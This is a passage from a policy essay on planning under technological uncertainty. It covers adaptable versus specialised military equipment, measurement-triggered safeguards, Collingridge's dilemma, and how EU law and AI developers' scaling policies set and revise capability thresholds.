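|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 200 | 70 |
| Adaptable | 130 | 130 | 30 |

A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret chooses the adaptable design. This is sensible if nobody can estimate the probability of success, but wasteful if the forecast is very reliable. With a 95 per cent chance of success, the fixed design costs only 105 on average.

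The threshold also depends on how well the adaptable design adapts. If it fails in 30 per cent of the cases where the forecast is wrong, and then needs replacing for 100, it is cheaper only when *p* is below 57 per cent. But failure may do harm beyond the price of a replacement. If soldiers' deaths or a lost battle are counted as a further 100 when a fixed design fails, a design that adapts perfectly is cheaper when *p* is below 85 per cent.

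Danzig's example of adaptable equipment is the B-52 bomber, which he describes as a flying box. It entered service in 1955 and has since carried weapons and flown missions that its designers could not have imagined. He contrasts it with the F-22, a fighter built for a narrow role. However, a large, slow bomber cannot safely do a fighter's work near modern air defences. Specialised equipment is worth buying when the task is certain and the second-best equipment would lose.

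Planners buying equipment with a shorter life don't need to forecast beyond the next few years. Danzig suggests treating drones more like computers than aircraft carriers, and experience in the war in Ukraine supports this. Drone makers there have changed radios and software within weeks when the enemy found a way to jam their drones. But frequent replacement requires factories, spare parts and retraining, and it makes little sense for a submarine that takes many years to build.

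Planners can also postpone part of the decision, for example by building a ship now and choosing its software just before delivery. In the example above, suppose a delay costs 10 and reveals which fixed design is right. The total cost is then 110, which is less than the cost of the adaptable design. It is also less, on average, than the cost of choosing a fixed design immediately, unless the forecast is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Waiting loses this advantage if planners learn nothing from the delay, or if troops need the equipment in the meantime.

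Danzig also wants the armed forces to pay for competing designs. The US Army bought MRAPs of about 18 tonnes for Iraq, while the Marines wanted vehicles of about 7 tonnes that their helicopters could carry. Rough ground in Afghanistan required a vehicle between these weights, and having both programmes made it easier to adapt. Some projects will fail and look like waste, but funding a variety can still be worthwhile. A government that had funded only RNA interference, as Kurzweil's favourite plan might suggest, would have had little to offer against Covid.

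### Acting on measurements

Planners can also decide in advance what they will do once a measurement reaches a set level, whenever that happens. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, links later improvements in London's flood defences to observed changes such as sea level rise. If the sea rises more slowly than expected, the city can delay the work.

The trigger for starting work on a safeguard has to leave enough time to build it. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the safeguard takes *L* months to build, work must start when the capability is at 2^(−L/d) of the dangerous level. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If the length of tasks it can complete doubles every seven months, work must start when it reaches about 49 hours. If the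 length doubles every four months, work must start at 20 hours. A planner who sets the trigger at 49 hours, expecting twelve months' warning, will have less than seven if the doubling time turns out to be four months.

With a trigger, planners therefore forecast the speed of progress over a much shorter period instead of forecasting the date. They also need a measure that is still reliable at the level they choose. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so even the earlier trigger in this example would be too high to measure with confidence.

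### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors warned at once that it was dangerous. Strong evidence that low levels of lead harm children arrived only decades later, when cars and refineries around the world relied on leaded petrol. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

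Faster change makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a technology must be in use for five years before researchers discover a harm. If it takes twenty years to reach half the population, regulators can still act before most people use it. If it takes four, more than half the population already depends on it by the time researchers discover the harm.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, watching for mistakes and keeping alternatives available. Danzig's advice is similar, and both have the same weakness, because some mistakes cannot be corrected and some defences work only if they are ready beforehand. A vaccine factory that opens two years after an outbreak cannot help anyone in the first wave. Kurzweil's most extreme example was a self-copying machine that spreads unnoticed through the living world and then destroys it in about 90 minutes. Such a machine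 may never be possible, but defences against an engineered virus would also need to be ready beforehand.

Waiting also has effects, because companies and other countries keep developing the technology in the meantime. Officials have the best case for acting early when a precaution imposes little burden or is easy to reverse and the harm would be permanent, and the best case for waiting when the precaution is burdensome and hard to reverse and the harm could be repaired. The choice is difficult when the precaution would be very burdensome and the harm would be severe.

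The 2003 hearing produced one modest response. Technopolis' *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), a blog post by the political scientist Langdon Winner, reports that the House added citizens' panels to the bill after he proposed them as a witness. The bill before the committee already included research on social effects and an outside review every three years. These measures cost little and did not require Congress to decide whether Kurzweil was right, but they gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous product.

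### AI policy in 2025 and 2026

The European Union's AI Act shows the risk of tying rules to dates. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose AI models during negotiations. Strict duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026, with a later date for AI built into regulated products.

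In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. The forecast that failed was about how fast the standards bodies would work, not how fast AI would advance. The delay spares companies from guessing how to comply, but it leaves job applicants and others without the planned protection for another sixteen months.

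The same law also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Computation is easy to count, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a developer can match the capability of a 10^25 model three years later with one twenty-seventh of the computation. The Commission can change the threshold, and will have to keep changing it if the trend continues.

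AI developers have made some of their commitments depend on tests of what their models can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set capability thresholds at which the company would need stronger safeguards, and committed it to pausing if those were not ready. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons.

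According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

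Some revision of the thresholds is reasonable, because the first ones were guesses about systems that did not exist yet. A company that pauses alone may also lose influence while others continue. But a threshold is much less useful if the company it restrains can rewrite it just as it becomes hard to comply with. A regulator or an independent evaluator could better judge whether a change corrects a mistake or avoids a burden.

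Waiting for a model to reach a capability threshold can leave little time to build safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" cybersecurity level, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first at the "Critical" level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI would restrict the model's full capabilities to a small group of testers. Restricting access takes days, but a safeguard that took a year to build would not have been ready by September if work on it had begun in February.

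The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says that fast, unpredictable progress leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The report discusses early warning systems and rules that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Such rules make the developer, who usually knows most about the system, responsible for resolving doubts about its safety. They can also delay useful products, since nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a very capable model is safe.

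Officials should demand stronger evidence for more expensive precautions. A safeguard that costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a $100 million loss is worth having if the chance of that loss is above 1 per cent, but if it costs $40 million, the chance must be above 40 per cent. Reporting serious incidents and protecting AI models from theft are cheap enough to justify on weak evidence. A long pause in developing the leading models would cost far more, so the case for it depends more heavily on estimates of the danger, about which experts still disagree.
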